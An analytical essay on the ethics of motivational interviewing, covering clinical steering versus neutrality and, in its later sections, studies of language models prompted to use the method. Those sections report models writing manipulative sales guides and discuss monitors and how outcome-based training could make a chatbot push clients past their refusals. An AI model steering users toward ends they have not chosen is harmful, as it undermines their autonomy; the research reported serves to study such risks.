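A nurse who does want to steer could say, "I think your brothers would cope better if they knew. If it's all right with you, I'll mostly ask about your reasons for telling them, and not much about your reasons against." A patient who agrees to this has consented to far more than Nadia did. This consent is still imperfect because a dying patient depends on the staff and may not want to disappoint them, so the nurse should ask again as the conversation goes on.

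Explaining the steering to the patient might also weaken the method, which Miller expects to work only as long as people don't feel "coerced or unduly influenced". But the nurse should explain it anyway. By Strudler's test, steering that stopped working once explained would have been manipulative all along, and if it still worked, she would lose nothing by being open.

A doctor could also just give her opinion, an option Black and Helgason don't weigh against the two kinds of MI. If she thinks the family should know, she can say so, explain why, and then explore both sides evenly. The patient can dispute a stated reason much more easily than a pattern in the doctor's questions. A doctor who has no idea whether telling the family would be good for the patient has no reason to steer her, even with her consent.

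### Who sorts the conversations?

Genetic counsellors help people decide whether to take genetic tests, and by tradition they stay neutral. In *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling*, Resnicow, Delacroix and colleagues (2022) propose that counsellors use persuasion when a test has a reasonable chance of finding a gene variant that would substantially change someone's treatment or monitoring, and good evidence shows that the change helps. Tests for inherited breast and ovarian cancer qualify if the patient meets clinical guidelines. The test for Huntington's disease doesn't, because its medical benefit is less clear and the decision depends more on what the patient wants to know. Under this proposal, counsellors should stay neutral about tests that don't qualify, and generally in gray areas too.

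Persuasive and neutral conversations use some of the same questions differently. A counsellor might ask a patient to rate the importance of a test from 0 to 10. A counsellor trying to persuade the patient would mainly ask why the number isn't lower, which brings out reasons for having the test. A neutral counsellor would also ask why it isn't higher.

Resnicow and colleagues are less careful about reflections. They suggest that nearly every type suits both kinds of conversation, which would include amplified reflections such as "You see absolutely no benefit in finding out." That statement is meant to make the patient argue for the test, so a counsellor who said it in a neutral conversation would no longer be neutral.

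Under this framework, the profession largely decides before the patient arrives which tests call for persuasion. An advantage is that, if guidelines settle this, a counsellor can't decide on the spot to push a test because the clinic earns money from it.

But the profession also has to decide what counts as a benefit, and to whom. Resnicow and colleagues count medical benefits to relatives, and list telling relatives about a hereditary condition among the cases for persuasion. Black and Helgason thought neutrality was preferable for a rather similar disclosure. The two cases do differ, because a sister who learns about a cancer gene can get screened, whereas the family of a dying patient can only prepare. Even so, a counsellor who steers a patient mainly for the sake of the patient's sister is doing what the developers ruled out in 2009.

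A test can also be medically useful without being good for a particular patient, such as a woman who dreads the result so much that she would rather not know. Resnicow and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is blurred and that counting psychological benefits could justify persuasion for more tests. Whoever defines "benefit" therefore strongly influences which patients counsellors may steer.

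Patients could do some of this sorting themselves. Resnicow and colleagues point out that a patient can autonomously choose to rely on a professional's advice. A counsellor could ask, "Would you like to know what I'd recommend, or would you rather think it through first?" The counsellor would then openly give a recommendation to patients who want one and help the others think through both sides, even for a test that the guidelines favor. Patients who think it through first could still ask for the recommendation afterwards.

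## Are the method's own safeguards enough?

Genetic counsellors can look up whether a test qualifies for persuasion, but most people who use MI have no list to consult and must rely on the method's own instructions, which are mainly to respect the client's autonomy and be compassionate. Black and Forsberg argue that these two instructions, even taken together, aren't enough for a practitioner to work out which changes to steer people toward. They ask what in the method would stop a salesperson, or an official who wants migrants to go along with their own deportation, from using it.

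### Where autonomy and compassion run out

If respecting people's autonomy means steering them only toward things they want, a bookmaker could use MI on a customer who loves thrills and wants to bet, and still respect her autonomy. He could ask what she enjoys about a long shot, reflect her excitement, and encourage a bet that might make her rich but will probably cost her a lot of money. Black and Forsberg are uneasy about this because what people want isn't always good for them.

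The same principle would also rule out some steering they think is right, such as a counsellor steering a man with HIV toward warning a sexual partner, even if he would rather keep quiet.

A defender could say that respecting autonomy might mean helping people do what they would still want after thinking it over, rather than what they want at the moment. Many gamblers would have lost interest in the bet by then, so this reply covers some of the bookmaker's customers. It doesn't cover the man who has HIV, because he may have thought about it for months and still not want to tell his partner. His silence is wrong because it endangers his partner, however carefully he decided on it.

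Compassion rules out the bookmaker, who is after the customer's money. But it concerns the practitioner's motives, and a well-meaning practitioner can be wrong. Black and Forsberg imagine an oncologist trained in MI who sincerely believes that a patient should have one more cycle of chemotherapy. She steers him toward it even though a great deal counts against it, perhaps including things he cares about. The developers' rule about personal stakes wouldn't apply to her either, since she gains nothing. If she had recommended the treatment, the patient could have asked for her reasons and disputed them. In a skilful MI session he voices the reasons for treatment himself, so he would have to dispute his own reasons instead of hers.

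Now suppose the oncologist is right that the treatment would be good for the patient, but the patient has decided against it. Using MI to get his consent would be paternalism, which means failing to respect someone's autonomy for the sake of their welfare. The MI spirit includes both compassion, which is a reason to try to persuade him, and respect for autonomy, which is a reason not to. Black and Forsberg find nothing in it that settles which should take priority.

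The developers might answer that the spirit of motivational interviewing already includes respect for the patient's right to decide. But the oncologist can fully accept that the decision is the patient's and still spend an hour trying to change it. Medical ethics holds that a competent patient's refusal normally stands, but she would have to look outside the method for that principle.

### Asking a grieving family

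In 2014 the same two authors had asked whether it would be ethical to use MI to get more families to consent to donating a dead relative's organs. Those who would benefit are strangers waiting for a transplant. In 2009 MI's developers required that a change be in the interest of the person who makes it, which seems to rule out this use unless giving consent comforts the family.

Black and Helgason report parts of the 2014 argument. Selective reinforcement is a worry here too, since some families may agree against their own values. Recognizing when this has happened requires knowing those values beforehand, and the person making the request has often only just met the family. The 2014 paper also expressed doubt that the staff who make these requests could realistically stay neutral.

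In organ donation, unlike most uses of MI, staff may have a record of what the person wanted that predates the conversation, because the dead person may have joined a donor register. Steering a family toward honoring that record is easier to defend than steering them without one. But the record doesn't cover the family's own values, and they may have religious objections or be unable to bear the idea. They also have to decide quickly and can't reverse the decision, whereas Nadia can go back to drinking wine if she regrets what she agreed to.

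The case for neutrality is even weaker when a family is deciding about donation after a relative's death than it is with living donors, whose own health is at risk. Staff could reasonably tell the family that they hope it will agree, and explain why. It is much harder to justify drawing out a widow's arguments for donation, an hour after her husband's death, without telling her that staff are doing so.

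### Five decisions in HIV care

Black and Forsberg later examined several decisions that people face in HIV care, such as whether to take pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a daily medicine that greatly reduces the risk of catching HIV. They assumed that the counsellors were competent, and drew tentative conclusions.

| Decision | May a counsellor steer? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to take PrEP | Yes, toward taking it | It is good for most people who take it and reduces infections in the community |
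| Whether to take PrEP or HIV treatment regularly | Yes, in most cases | Missed doses harm the patient and can put others at risk |
| Whether to tell someone at risk of infection | Yes, always | It is hard to justify exposing people who don't know |
| Whether to tell friends and family who are not at risk | Generally no | Telling them can bring support, but also rejection or violence |
| Whether to tell the family that death is near | Neutrality is preferable, but open steering may be better than neutrality done badly | Whether it is good for the patient depends on their wishes and situation |

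The verdict on PrEP depends heavily on conditions outside counselling. Some people who don't take it may feel safer because others do, and use condoms less. Condomless sex also spreads other infections. Black and Forsberg therefore want public education, accessible sexual health services and help with taking the medicine regularly alongside counselling. They add that the risk of manipulation varies with how well a community accepts PrEP, presumably because more clients will be reluctant where few people want it. The same counselling could therefore be much easier to justify in one city than in another.

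A patient who takes HIV medicine irregularly has more virus in the blood and risks developing a drug-resistant strain. Black and Forsberg think that with some patients the counsellor should perhaps stop aiming at regular use and help them decide whether to take the medicine at all. With a patient who is firmly opposed, they suggest, it might even be acceptable to steer toward stopping, at least for a while. This is surprising, since people who stop treatment usually get sicker and more infectious. Compassion alone isn't enough for a counsellor to judge whether stopping makes sense for a particular patient, because that depends on virology.

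Black and Forsberg reject neutrality about whether clients with HIV should tell people at risk, because it would treat silence as a legitimate choice. They hold to this even if telling leaves the client worse off, which conflicts with the developers' 2009 rule. Miller's waitress would probably agree with Black and Forsberg. Treatment can also change what the client is deciding. Someone whose treatment keeps the virus at undetectable levels doesn't pass it on through sex, so for a client who takes the pills every day, telling a partner can become a matter of confiding in them rather than warning them.

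Black and Forsberg consider an argument for steering clients toward disclosing their HIV status to friends and family who aren't at risk of infection. A counsellor who accepts stigma as a reason for silence may seem to endorse the stigma, and people might get over their prejudice sooner if more people with HIV were open about it. Black and Forsberg still favor neutrality, which seems right because a client shouldn't have to risk a beating to improve public attitudes.

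They then weaken this conclusion by also applying the argument about skill from end-of-life care here, where it is much less persuasive. If a client's partner may turn violent, discussing both sides clumsily is surely safer than competently pushing the client to tell him.

### Who does the weighing?

None of these judgments comes from the MI spirit. In general, Black and Forsberg would weigh the expected benefit to the client and others, and how far the counselling is likely to respect autonomy. They would also consider any social or institutional conditions that affect either, such as the poverty that Smith and Kyriacou describe among families in social work.

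Black and Forsberg also think it necessary to accept that MI may manipulate some people, and to discuss frankly when the benefits justify that risk. This is more candid than insisting, as the developers did in 2009, that nobody can manufacture motivation that isn't there. It is also riskier, because a list of factors without weights can support many conclusions, and "benefit to others" is a broad category. A detective could apply the list to a terrorism suspect and conclude that the benefits justified a little manipulation.

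Perhaps for this reason, Black and Forsberg say that individual practitioners and institutions shouldn't be left to decide for themselves what is permissible, but they don't say who should decide instead. Resnicow and colleagues' scheme for genetic tests is one possible model, because a profession that sorts decisions in advance and in public has to give reasons that outsiders can challenge. A professional body can be self-serving too, but it would find this harder to hide than a clinic that needs to fill its beds.

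Defenders of MI have two good replies. The first is that MI may well be better than usual care, than leaving each practitioner to improvise, or than doing nothing, which is a comparison Black and Forsberg call for. A doctor who scolds a patient for missing pills shows no more respect than one who asks what gets in the way. Black and Helgason think that both steering and neutral MI are better than having no system for discussing death with patients, partly because either would get doctors and patients to talk about telling the family.

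This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to ban MI, but a clinic could also offer MI without the steering. Trials that removed the steering have had mixed results on whether drinkers do worse without it, and results on drinking may not apply to HIV medicine. Still, a clinic that defends steering by its benefits needs evidence that the steering produces them.

The other reply is that the developers never meant the spirit of MI to replace professional ethics. Their 2002 guidelines on personal investment and power take into account the practitioner's job, which is the kind of outside factor that Black and Forsberg want considered.

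The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear, at least when practitioners are also bound by professional ethics. A nurse has a code of conduct, a licensing body and a complaints procedure, while nothing comparable requires the bookmaker to put his customers' welfare first. Even in a licensed profession, people may rely on the spirit more than its developers intended, as the review for veterinarians did when it called the spirit the main safeguard against sales pressure.

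In 2025, Forsberg and colleagues, including Miller, promised an article on ethical criticisms. It may settle some of this, but it doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

### What therapists say in real sessions

Clients might also protect themselves by saying when a counsellor's reflection is wrong, and the developers encourage counsellors to treat reflections as guesses that the client may correct. Maagaard and Nielsen (2025), in *Motivational interviewing and the reframing of identity*, looked closely at how this works in practice. They had ten recordings transcribed in full, chosen at random from 341 first sessions in a Danish trial of treatment for people over 60 with alcohol problems. They then picked three that differed as much as possible in how ready the client was to change, why the client had come, and how the therapist responded.

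Nadia's counsellor chose among things that Nadia had said. The Danish therapists did that too, but they also added things.

Niklas, a retired factory worker, goes months without drinking and then drinks up to two bottles of spirits a day. He describes himself as someone things happen to. He got bored when he retired, his daughter got him to seek treatment, and another therapist suggested the trial. The therapist tells him he is the kind of person who is keen for science to benefit from his experiences, and he agrees. When he says he gets "moral hangovers" because he has let people down, the therapist reframes this as a wish to be the person he wants to be.

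Niklas doesn't entirely accept the new version. He says he loves the taste of snaps, and he keeps returning to the moral hangover until the therapist uses the phrase too. When the therapist tells him that he has found a strategy in coming to the clinic, he answers, "That's both right and wrong, what you're saying," and explains how badly he misses the snaps between bouts. His replies show how a client can resist a therapist who gets ahead of him.

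Olive is less assertive. She is unsure about treatment, and the therapist at first handles this well, asking her for the worst and the best that could come of it and reminding her that she can leave whenever she likes. Olive later says that it takes a long time to decide to stop because one finds "117 excuses". The therapist draws her a circle of change, in which people move from not seeing a problem, through ambivalence, to decision and action. She fills in the ambivalent stage with details from Olive's life, at one point speaking as if she were Olive and saying that she has a sweet daughter and wants to be a good mother to her. Olive says little but "yes" as the therapist moves her around the circle. The therapist then tells Olive that she has already made the decision by coming to the clinic.

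Olive says that she is never going to drink so much again, then adds that other people have probably said the same. This is a sensible doubt about her own promise, but the therapist passes over it and replies, "But you've firmly decided that things must be different."

The therapist has less to change with the third client, Clara, who contacted the clinic herself after she arrived drunk at a New Year's party and realized that something was badly wrong. Clara also describes a visit shortly before Christmas when her daughters found her very drunk and talked to her about it the next day. The therapist says that Clara must have raised them well, since they react when something is wrong. This remark interprets a humiliating story kindly and also points Clara in a direction she had already chosen.

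Maagaard and Nielsen conclude that, besides drawing out clients' existing motivation, the therapists helped create motivation by telling each client a story in which the client was stronger and more decisive. Maagaard and Nielsen are sympathetic to this and think it may give people faith that they can change, but they also think it leaves unclear whose story it is and whose goals it serves.

Their findings make it harder to believe the developers' claim that counsellors can't manufacture motivation. They are also relevant to the trickery account of manipulation, on which it matters whether the client ends up with a false belief. The therapist's remark "You've firmly decided" was premature at best. But such a remark may become true because the therapist makes it, as when a coach tells a nervous runner that she is ready. If Olive had stopped drinking, she might later have been grateful for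 the remark.

Three sessions chosen for their variety can't show how common any of this is. Maagaard and Nielsen worked from transcripts, so they couldn't consider tone or pauses much, and they don't report what the clients thought of the sessions or whether they drank less. It would have been useful to play Olive the recording and ask her what she thought of the session. But the three sessions do show that the chance to object protects some clients better than others. It worked for Niklas because he was willing to contradict a therapist several times in one conversation, and people who are ashamed, tired or eager to please are less likely to do that.

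### A method that says yes to both

E. Summerson Carr, an anthropologist who also teaches social work at the University of Chicago, studied how people learn MI and pass it on, and described them in the book *Working the Difference*. In the University of Chicago Press's *Five Questions with E. Summerson Carr*, Carr sums up MI's answer to whether it directs clients or respects their autonomy as "MI says yes." Carr finds the same answer to other awkward choices, such as whether MI is scientific or spiritual, and thinks this refusal to choose helps explain why so many professions have adopted it.

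Carr isn't hostile to the method. Carr's earlier book was about American addiction treatment built on the idea of denial, which assumed that the professional already knew the truth about the client and measured recovery by how far the client came to agree. That professional was often also the client's main link to housing and food. In an interview with Gershon about the newer book, Carr calls MI's replacement of denial with ambivalence a profound change, because it gives both people more room to work out what the problem is. This is good evidence for the reply that MI is better than what came before. Carr adds that the change doesn't by itself make the two people equal in power, though it feels better to those involved, "perhaps especially the helping professional".

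That last remark should worry anyone who relies on practitioners to notice when they are pushing too hard. A counsellor who bullied a client in the old style could see the client getting angry, but in the new style both may leave pleased even if the counsellor has decided for the client rather than helped her decide. The steering can also be very slight. Maagaard and Nielsen draw on earlier work in which Carr and a colleague found that skilled practitioners used even pauses to direct clients, which let them "say something in the moments that they say nothing".

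Carr's account of the trainers also helps explain why nobody polices the method. Many see teaching MI as "paying it forward", a generous act toward people they may never meet. According to Carr, this means not observing boundaries, since it would be presumptuous to decide that an audience is unworthy of MI or unable to appreciate it. The audiences Carr mentions include doctors in China and California's prison system. This attitude is attractive but hard to reconcile with the developers' own warnings, which require trainers to consider who is asking for training and sometimes refuse.

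Official approval doesn't provide the missing safeguards. American agencies and insurers are much more willing to pay for a method that counts as "evidence-based", and the label can lead whole states to adopt it. Miller told Carr that the main federal registry had "a very low bar" when he applied. A method could qualify with a single randomized trial, even if the trial didn't show that the method helped. MI has far more evidence than that, but a prison that buys training because of the label has learned very little about MI's benefits and nothing about whether its own staff should be steering prisoners.

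Trainers and researchers score practitioners' work for both skill and spirit. These scores can reveal that a counsellor lectures or interrupts, but they are less reliable as a guide to good counselling. Forsberg and colleagues point out that in one meta-analysis of MI in medical care, the studies that measured fidelity found smaller effects than those that didn't, and they suspect that the scores miss something important. The scores are an even weaker check on ethics, because raters take the target behavior as given and score how the counsellor pursues it. The session in which the therapist told Olive that she had firmly decided scored above or close to the recommended threshold for good MI.

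## Do language models respect the limits when asked to use the method?

A human counsellor can turn down a job, as Rollnick did in the case of the injured woman and her attorney. People can now also get motivational interviewing from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer only has to write a prompt that tells the model, in ordinary language, what role to play and what to discuss. The developer could be a clinic or a jeweller, so it matters whether the model will carry out a use of MI that Miller and Rollnick ruled out.

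### Diamonds and cigarettes

Kong and Moon (2025) tested this in *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, using three models from OpenAI and two small ones from Meta. They counted any help with selling as unethical because they took their standard from the method's developers, whose statement about the diamond company they date to 2016.

Each model first took a 22-question multiple-choice test that researchers have used to check what treatment providers know about MI. One question is about when a therapist may give advice. Kong and Moon then asked the models to use MI to sell five products they considered neutral (diamonds, water, phones, books and clothes) and five they considered harmful (alcohol, alcoholic beverages, cigarettes, tobacco and vapes). They worded each request in three ways, which made 30 requests per model and 150 answers in all. Two researchers sorted the answers by whether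 the model refused or helped, and disagreed about 11 before discussing them.

Kong and Moon also repeated the requests with a longer prompt, which they call "Chain-of-Ethic". It instructs the model to reflect on the purpose and ethical use of MI before answering.

| Model | Knowledge test | Helped sell neutral products (of 15) | Helped sell harmful products (of 15) | Neutral, with the longer prompt | Harmful, with the longer prompt |
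|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 15 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 15 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 15 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 77% | 15 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 77% | 15 | 7 | 15 | 1 |
| All five | | 75 of 75 | 13 of 75 | 42 of 75 | 1 of 75 |

GPT-4o answered nearly every question about MI correctly but still explained how to sell every neutral product. Its guide to selling diamonds follows the four processes of MI, from engaging the customer to planning the purchase.

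The models' refusals depended on how dangerous the product was, although the developers' rule is about who benefits. Llama 3.2 refused one request about alcohol partly because a seller's goal may conflict with the goal of MI. That reason applies equally to phones, but the same model wrote a script for selling one to a customer who says the old phone is fine. In the script, the salesperson asks what the customer likes about the old phone, and the customer says it is easy to use and has a good battery. The salesperson then uses these reasons for keeping the phone as reasons to replace it, remarking that the customer seems to value simplicity and reliability and suggesting a new phone that would make life even easier.

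The longer prompt helped a lot, except with Llama 3.2 and neutral products. But Kong and Moon included no legitimate requests, such as using MI to help someone take their medication, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The longer prompt may have made some models better at recognizing misuse and others just more likely to refuse.

Another of their experiments suggests that both things happened. They asked the models to label the 150 earlier answers as ethical or unethical. GPT-3.5 did best, with 56% right, but calling every answer unethical would have scored 59%. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o rose from 43% to 81%. It caught 61 of the 88 unethical answers, up from 7, and mislabeled only two refusals as unethical. GPT-4 also caught more of the unethical answers, but mostly because it had become readier to answer "unethical". The number of refusals it mislabeled rose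 from 15 to 43, out of 62.

The newest of the five models is a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same test on models from 2026. Newer models may well refuse more often, but greater knowledge of MI wouldn't be enough to make them refuse, since the model with the most knowledge of MI in 2025 helped with every neutral product.

### Advising a salesperson

A model that tells a salesperson how to use MI is more like a trainer, and hasn't manipulated anybody itself. Miller refused to train the woman who sold private jets, and by that standard the models failed. But their only failure was giving instructions that the salesperson could find in a published textbook.

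Much of the advice is also harmless. In GPT-4o's sample conversation, a customer wants a beautiful ring but worries about spending too much. The salesperson repeats both points and asks which qualities of the ring matter most, which is ordinary good service. GPT-4's guide, however, recommends dealing with a customer's hesitation "indirectly", for example by emphasizing the emotional value of diamonds. This is much closer to what worries critics of MI, because the salesperson steers the customer away from the doubt without answering it. Kong and Moon put both answers in their worst category, so their totals combine advice that would mislead customers with advice that mostly encourages shop assistants to listen.

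A model that talks to the customer itself would be a more serious problem. A jeweller could put one on its website with a prompt to use MI, and the model would then choose which half of each of the customer's sentences to repeat. Kong and Moon's study had no customer in it, so it can't show what a model would do there. Researchers could test this by having a customer say that they love the ring but are saving for a deposit on a flat, and counting how often the model follows up on each remark. A model that refuses to write a sales guide might still steer this customer if its prompt said its job was to help people decide. Another might write the guide but bring up the deposit in conversation.

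### A chatbot for smokers

Researchers have mostly prompted models to use MI for more beneficial purposes than selling jewelry. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes MIBot, which engineers and clinicians in Toronto designed for smokers who are torn about quitting. MIBot runs on a slightly earlier version of GPT-4o than the one that wrote the guide to selling diamonds.

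Their first prompt was only a few sentences long and relied on what the model had already learned about MI. The team tested each version on smokers played by colleagues and by a second copy of GPT-4o. In one case, the second copy played a man who works 60 hours a week and whose wife and doctor keep telling him to quit. Every two weeks, the team reviewed the transcripts and changed the prompt to fix whatever the clinicians disliked. Early versions talked too much, brought up smoking too quickly and made assumptions about how much the client smoked. In the final prompt, the team instructed the model to keep its replies short, get permission before giving advice, and leave planning until the client shows signs of being ready, such as less sustain talk.

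Three more copies of GPT-4o, called observers, monitor the conversation. One detects when the client wants to finish, and another detects clients who deliberately go off topic. The third, the moderator, checks MIBot's replies for anything that encourages self-harm or sustain talk. If it finds any, the system writes a new reply. The moderator allows neutral reflections of why someone likes smoking, but not replies that encourage them to continue. This is sensible in a program for smokers, but no observer checks whether MIBot is pushing a reluctant smoker too hard. The only safeguard against that is an instruction in the prompt to slow down if the client seems defensive.

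The team then recruited 106 smokers online, most of whom had little confidence that they could quit. The smokers typically talked to MIBot for about 19 minutes. A week later, their average confidence had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Ali and colleagues made this their main measure because confidence predicts quitting better than the other two ratings they collected. The smokers' rating of how important it was to quit rose by half a point, and their readiness to start right away didn't rise significantly.

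The study had no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of the gain MIBot caused. People selected for low scores tend to score higher the next time even without any intervention. The team also paid the participants, who may have wanted to please. An older MIBot that asked scripted questions raised confidence by 1.3 points, which suggests that much of the gain doesn't depend on a fluent counsellor, although the two studies aren't strictly comparable.

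The gain might also fade. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* reports a controlled trial of a different chatbot among people awaiting treatment for eating disorders. Chatbot users' confidence that they could change rose straight after the conversation, while the control group's stayed the same. The users' confidence then fell, and by the last follow-up it was not significantly higher than at the start.

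Ali and colleagues planned a randomized trial of MIBot against a simpler digital program, but no results seem to have appeared yet. The University of California, San Francisco began a randomized trial of another MI chatbot for smokers in September 2025. The university plans to enroll 440 people, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing*.

MIBot looks acceptable under the developers' rules. Quitting is good for smokers, and the researchers weren't selling them anything. But the people who wrote the prompt made those choices. A vape company could keep nearly all of the prompt and change the aim from quitting to switching to the company's product. GPT-4o refused almost every open request to help sell harmful products, including vapes, but this prompt wouldn't need to mention selling. Switching might even be an improvement for some heavy smokers, which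 would make the company's stake easier to overlook.

### What fidelity scores measure

The vape company's chatbot could also score very well on fidelity. Ali and colleagues report that 98% of what MIBot said adhered to MI, compared with 92% for good human demonstrations and 48% for poor ones. Copies of GPT-4o did this scoring too. They split the transcripts into single thoughts and sorted these into the categories of an established coding manual. On a sample of ten transcripts, their results matched human ratings fairly well.

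Questions, reflections and affirmations count in a counsellor's favor, while unrequested advice, orders, warnings and confrontation count against. Ali and colleagues scored a little generously, counting every question as adherent, whereas the manual counts only open ones. The 98% figure therefore mainly shows that MIBot asked and reflected a lot and hardly ever lectured. That is an achievement, since many human helpers find it hard not to lecture, but it has little to do with whether MIBot should have been steering anyone.

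The MITI, the scoring system researchers most often use for human counselors, includes broader judgments. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, ask raters to listen to about 20 minutes of a session and score the counselor from 1 to 5 on cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk, partnership and empathy. Raters also count particular behaviors, such as reflections.

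Raters must know the target behavior before they start, because the first two scores depend on how well the counsellor pursues it. A counsellor gets a 5 for cultivating change talk by shaping the client's statements in favor of change over a series of exchanges. Giving both sides equal time is an example of a 3. For softening sustain talk, the examples of a 4 include "lack of curiosity and focus on client's reasons to maintain the status quo". Nadia's counsellor would score well on this measure, since she never asked about the hour with the wine.

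Moyers and colleagues say a session with little effort to cultivate change talk may still be "highly empathic and clinically appropriate", and they don't claim that a high score always means good counselling.

The partnership score gives clients some protection. Counsellors who prescribe the goals or force an agenda on the client get a 1, and those who genuinely negotiate the goals can get a 5. But a tactful jeweller could score well on partnership by letting a customer set the budget, pick the stone and decide when to buy. If the raters' form gave "buying a ring" as the target, the jeweller would also gain points for not lingering on the customer's worries about money. None of the four scores depends on who profits from the target, and only partnership relates to who chose it.

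### Why chatbots score so well

Chatbots also have an advantage on these scores that is unrelated to ethics. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) used the MITI to test ten models available at the end of May 2025. Eight reached at least a fair standard on all four main measures. The best three then rewrote an addiction psychiatrist's side of 34 real sessions, with the clients' words unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7.

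Jha and colleagues warn that this may be a "measurement artefact". The psychiatrist's typical turn was seven words long and Gemini's was 27. When a client described his father drinking spirits straight, the psychiatrist asked, "No dilution?" Gemini told the client that he had drawn a clear line about drinking and that his father was way over it. A remark like Gemini's is scored as a complex reflection, but a well-timed "yeah" gets no credit. The clients' words were fixed, so the study can't show how this client would have reacted to Gemini's remark.

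Most of the models seldom affirmed clients, sought their collaboration or reminded them that the choice was theirs, though Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better. Reminding clients that they may say no is the part of MI that most directly protects them, so it is a poor sign that models could reach a good standard while rarely doing it.

The MITI leaves out the client's change talk, as CASAA points out, so some researchers measure that as well. In MIBot's conversations, 59% of smokers' statements for or against change were change talk, slightly more than in the good human demonstrations. Recruiting real clients is slow, so many researchers have another model play the client.

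Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a good reason to distrust these simulated clients in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*. They prompted GPT-5.2 to counsel badly on purpose, by arguing with smokers and confronting them. It still got 89% of ordinary simulated smokers to commit to a next step. They then built stricter simulated smokers, who could walk out and who revealed their reasons only when the counsellor asked properly. The bad counsellor persuaded none of them, and the success rate of MIBot's prompt fell from 94% to 23%.

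The stricter smokers are better at exposing a clumsy counsellor, but Zhu and colleagues count only a move toward change as success, as did the researchers who ran the drinking trials. In *CAMI*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) based their 38 simulated clients only on people whom human counsellors had successfully motivated, so the test couldn't show whether a model would accept a client's reasonable refusal.

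The researchers also give the model its goal in these tests. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), whose counsellors have had extra training, leaves a blank in the prompt for the client's goal. Anyone who reused that prompt could fill the blank with "buying a ring", and raters using the MITI would then treat the purchase as the target.

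## What would training for behavior change do to the safeguards?

A chatbot's goals are harder to see when they come from training than when they are written in its prompt. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies, a program scores them, and engineers adjust the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If steering people raises the score, the model will tend to steer them, even if nobody told it to.

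The effect on the safeguards depends a lot on what the program scores. An outcome reward scores what the client does, such as whether a smoker has quit six months later, while a process reward scores how the counsellor behaves, such as whether it asked permission before giving advice.

Health researchers already use reinforcement learning to change behavior. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) cites one algorithm for persuading people to quit smoking and be physically active, and another that ran in an oral health trial. No published study seems to have trained an MI chatbot on whether real clients change, so the evidence on the effects of such training comes from similar systems.

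### Is a training objective a stake?

Miller and Rollnick defined having an investment as standing to gain or lose from the client's choice. By that definition, a trained model probably has none. It earns no salary and has no beds to fill, and once training is over, nothing happens to it if Nadia stops drinking.

But they worried about investments because investments affect a counsellor's choices, and training can have the same effect. A clinic could pay fixed salaries, never mention results, and each year renew only the contracts of the counsellors whose clients changed most, without saying why. After ten years it would be full of counsellors who push, even though none of them was working for a bonus. Training with an outcome reward selects among replies in much the same way, but far faster.

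The disinterested counsellor test leads to the same conclusion. Someone with nothing to gain would steer some clients toward a change and leave others alone. Training a model to maximize the number of changes rewards steering everyone except those on whom it fails. It therefore makes sense to treat the training objective as a personal investment when applying the rule, though it isn't literally one. The objective is also easier to overlook than a bonus, because a finished model has no such payment to disclose.

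The operator's commercial stake is a separate issue from how the model was trained. A charity that earns nothing from its quit-smoking chatbot could train it on quit rates and end up with a pushy counsellor. A jeweller could prompt a model that was never trained on outcomes to deliver a sales pitch. An auditor would need to check both the accounts and the training to catch both problems.

The two can also occur together. If an insurer pays a company for every smoker who quits, the company has a financial interest in choosing an outcome reward, which then trains the counsellor to serve that interest. Rollnick refused the injured woman's case for a similar reason.

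### What happens to each safeguard

**Compassion.** A reward based on outcomes doesn't measure motives, so a caring reply and a calculating one score the same if the client changes. It can also penalize the caring reply. Stopping suddenly can be dangerous for someone who has drunk heavily for years, so a compassionate counsellor would send them to a doctor first. A reward that counts days without alcohol would penalize that advice because it delays stopping.

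**Autonomy.** Telling clients that the choice is theirs can make them more willing to change, because it gives them less to resist. Training for behavior change would preserve this reminder wherever it had that effect, but would penalize a counsellor for accepting a refusal that more conversation might have overcome. The counsellor would keep telling clients they are free to refuse, but would be less likely to accept a refusal.

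**Low investment.** Rewarding a model for behavior change removes this safeguard, for the reasons above. Even if a company gives up every commercial interest in the outcome, it can still train a model that favors that outcome.

Outcome rewards penalize **equipoise** more directly than the other safeguards. Going over both sides tends to leave undecided people less committed to a change, and the model earns the same reward for a client who thinks carefully and decides against changing as for one who never listened. To train on conversations with couples deciding whether to have children, engineers would have to count one answer as success. They could reward reaching a decision instead, but then the model might hurry people who need more time.

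**Fit with values.** Rewarding a model for behavior change would preserve this safeguard where it helps produce the change. People probably find it easier to make changes they care about, so the model would learn to ask what matters to them. But the reward wouldn't train it to ask whether something else matters more, so with Nadia it could simply rely on her love for her son.

### A hundred clients

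As an invented example, suppose 100 ambivalent clients are considering the same change, which would suit 60 of them and not the other 40. After a balanced conversation, 50 of the 60 change and so do 4 of the 40. After one-sided evoking, the figures are 55 and 20. One-sided evoking ranks higher if the score is how many clients change (75 against 54), but the balanced conversation ranks higher if the score is how many make the choice that suits them (86 against 75).

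| How the counsellor talks | Suited clients who change (of 60) | Unsuited clients who change (of 40) | All changes | Suitable minus unsuitable changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced with everyone | 50 | 4 | 54 | 46 |
| One-sided with everyone | 55 | 20 | 75 | 35 |
| One-sided with suited clients, balanced with the others | 55 | 4 | 59 | 51 |

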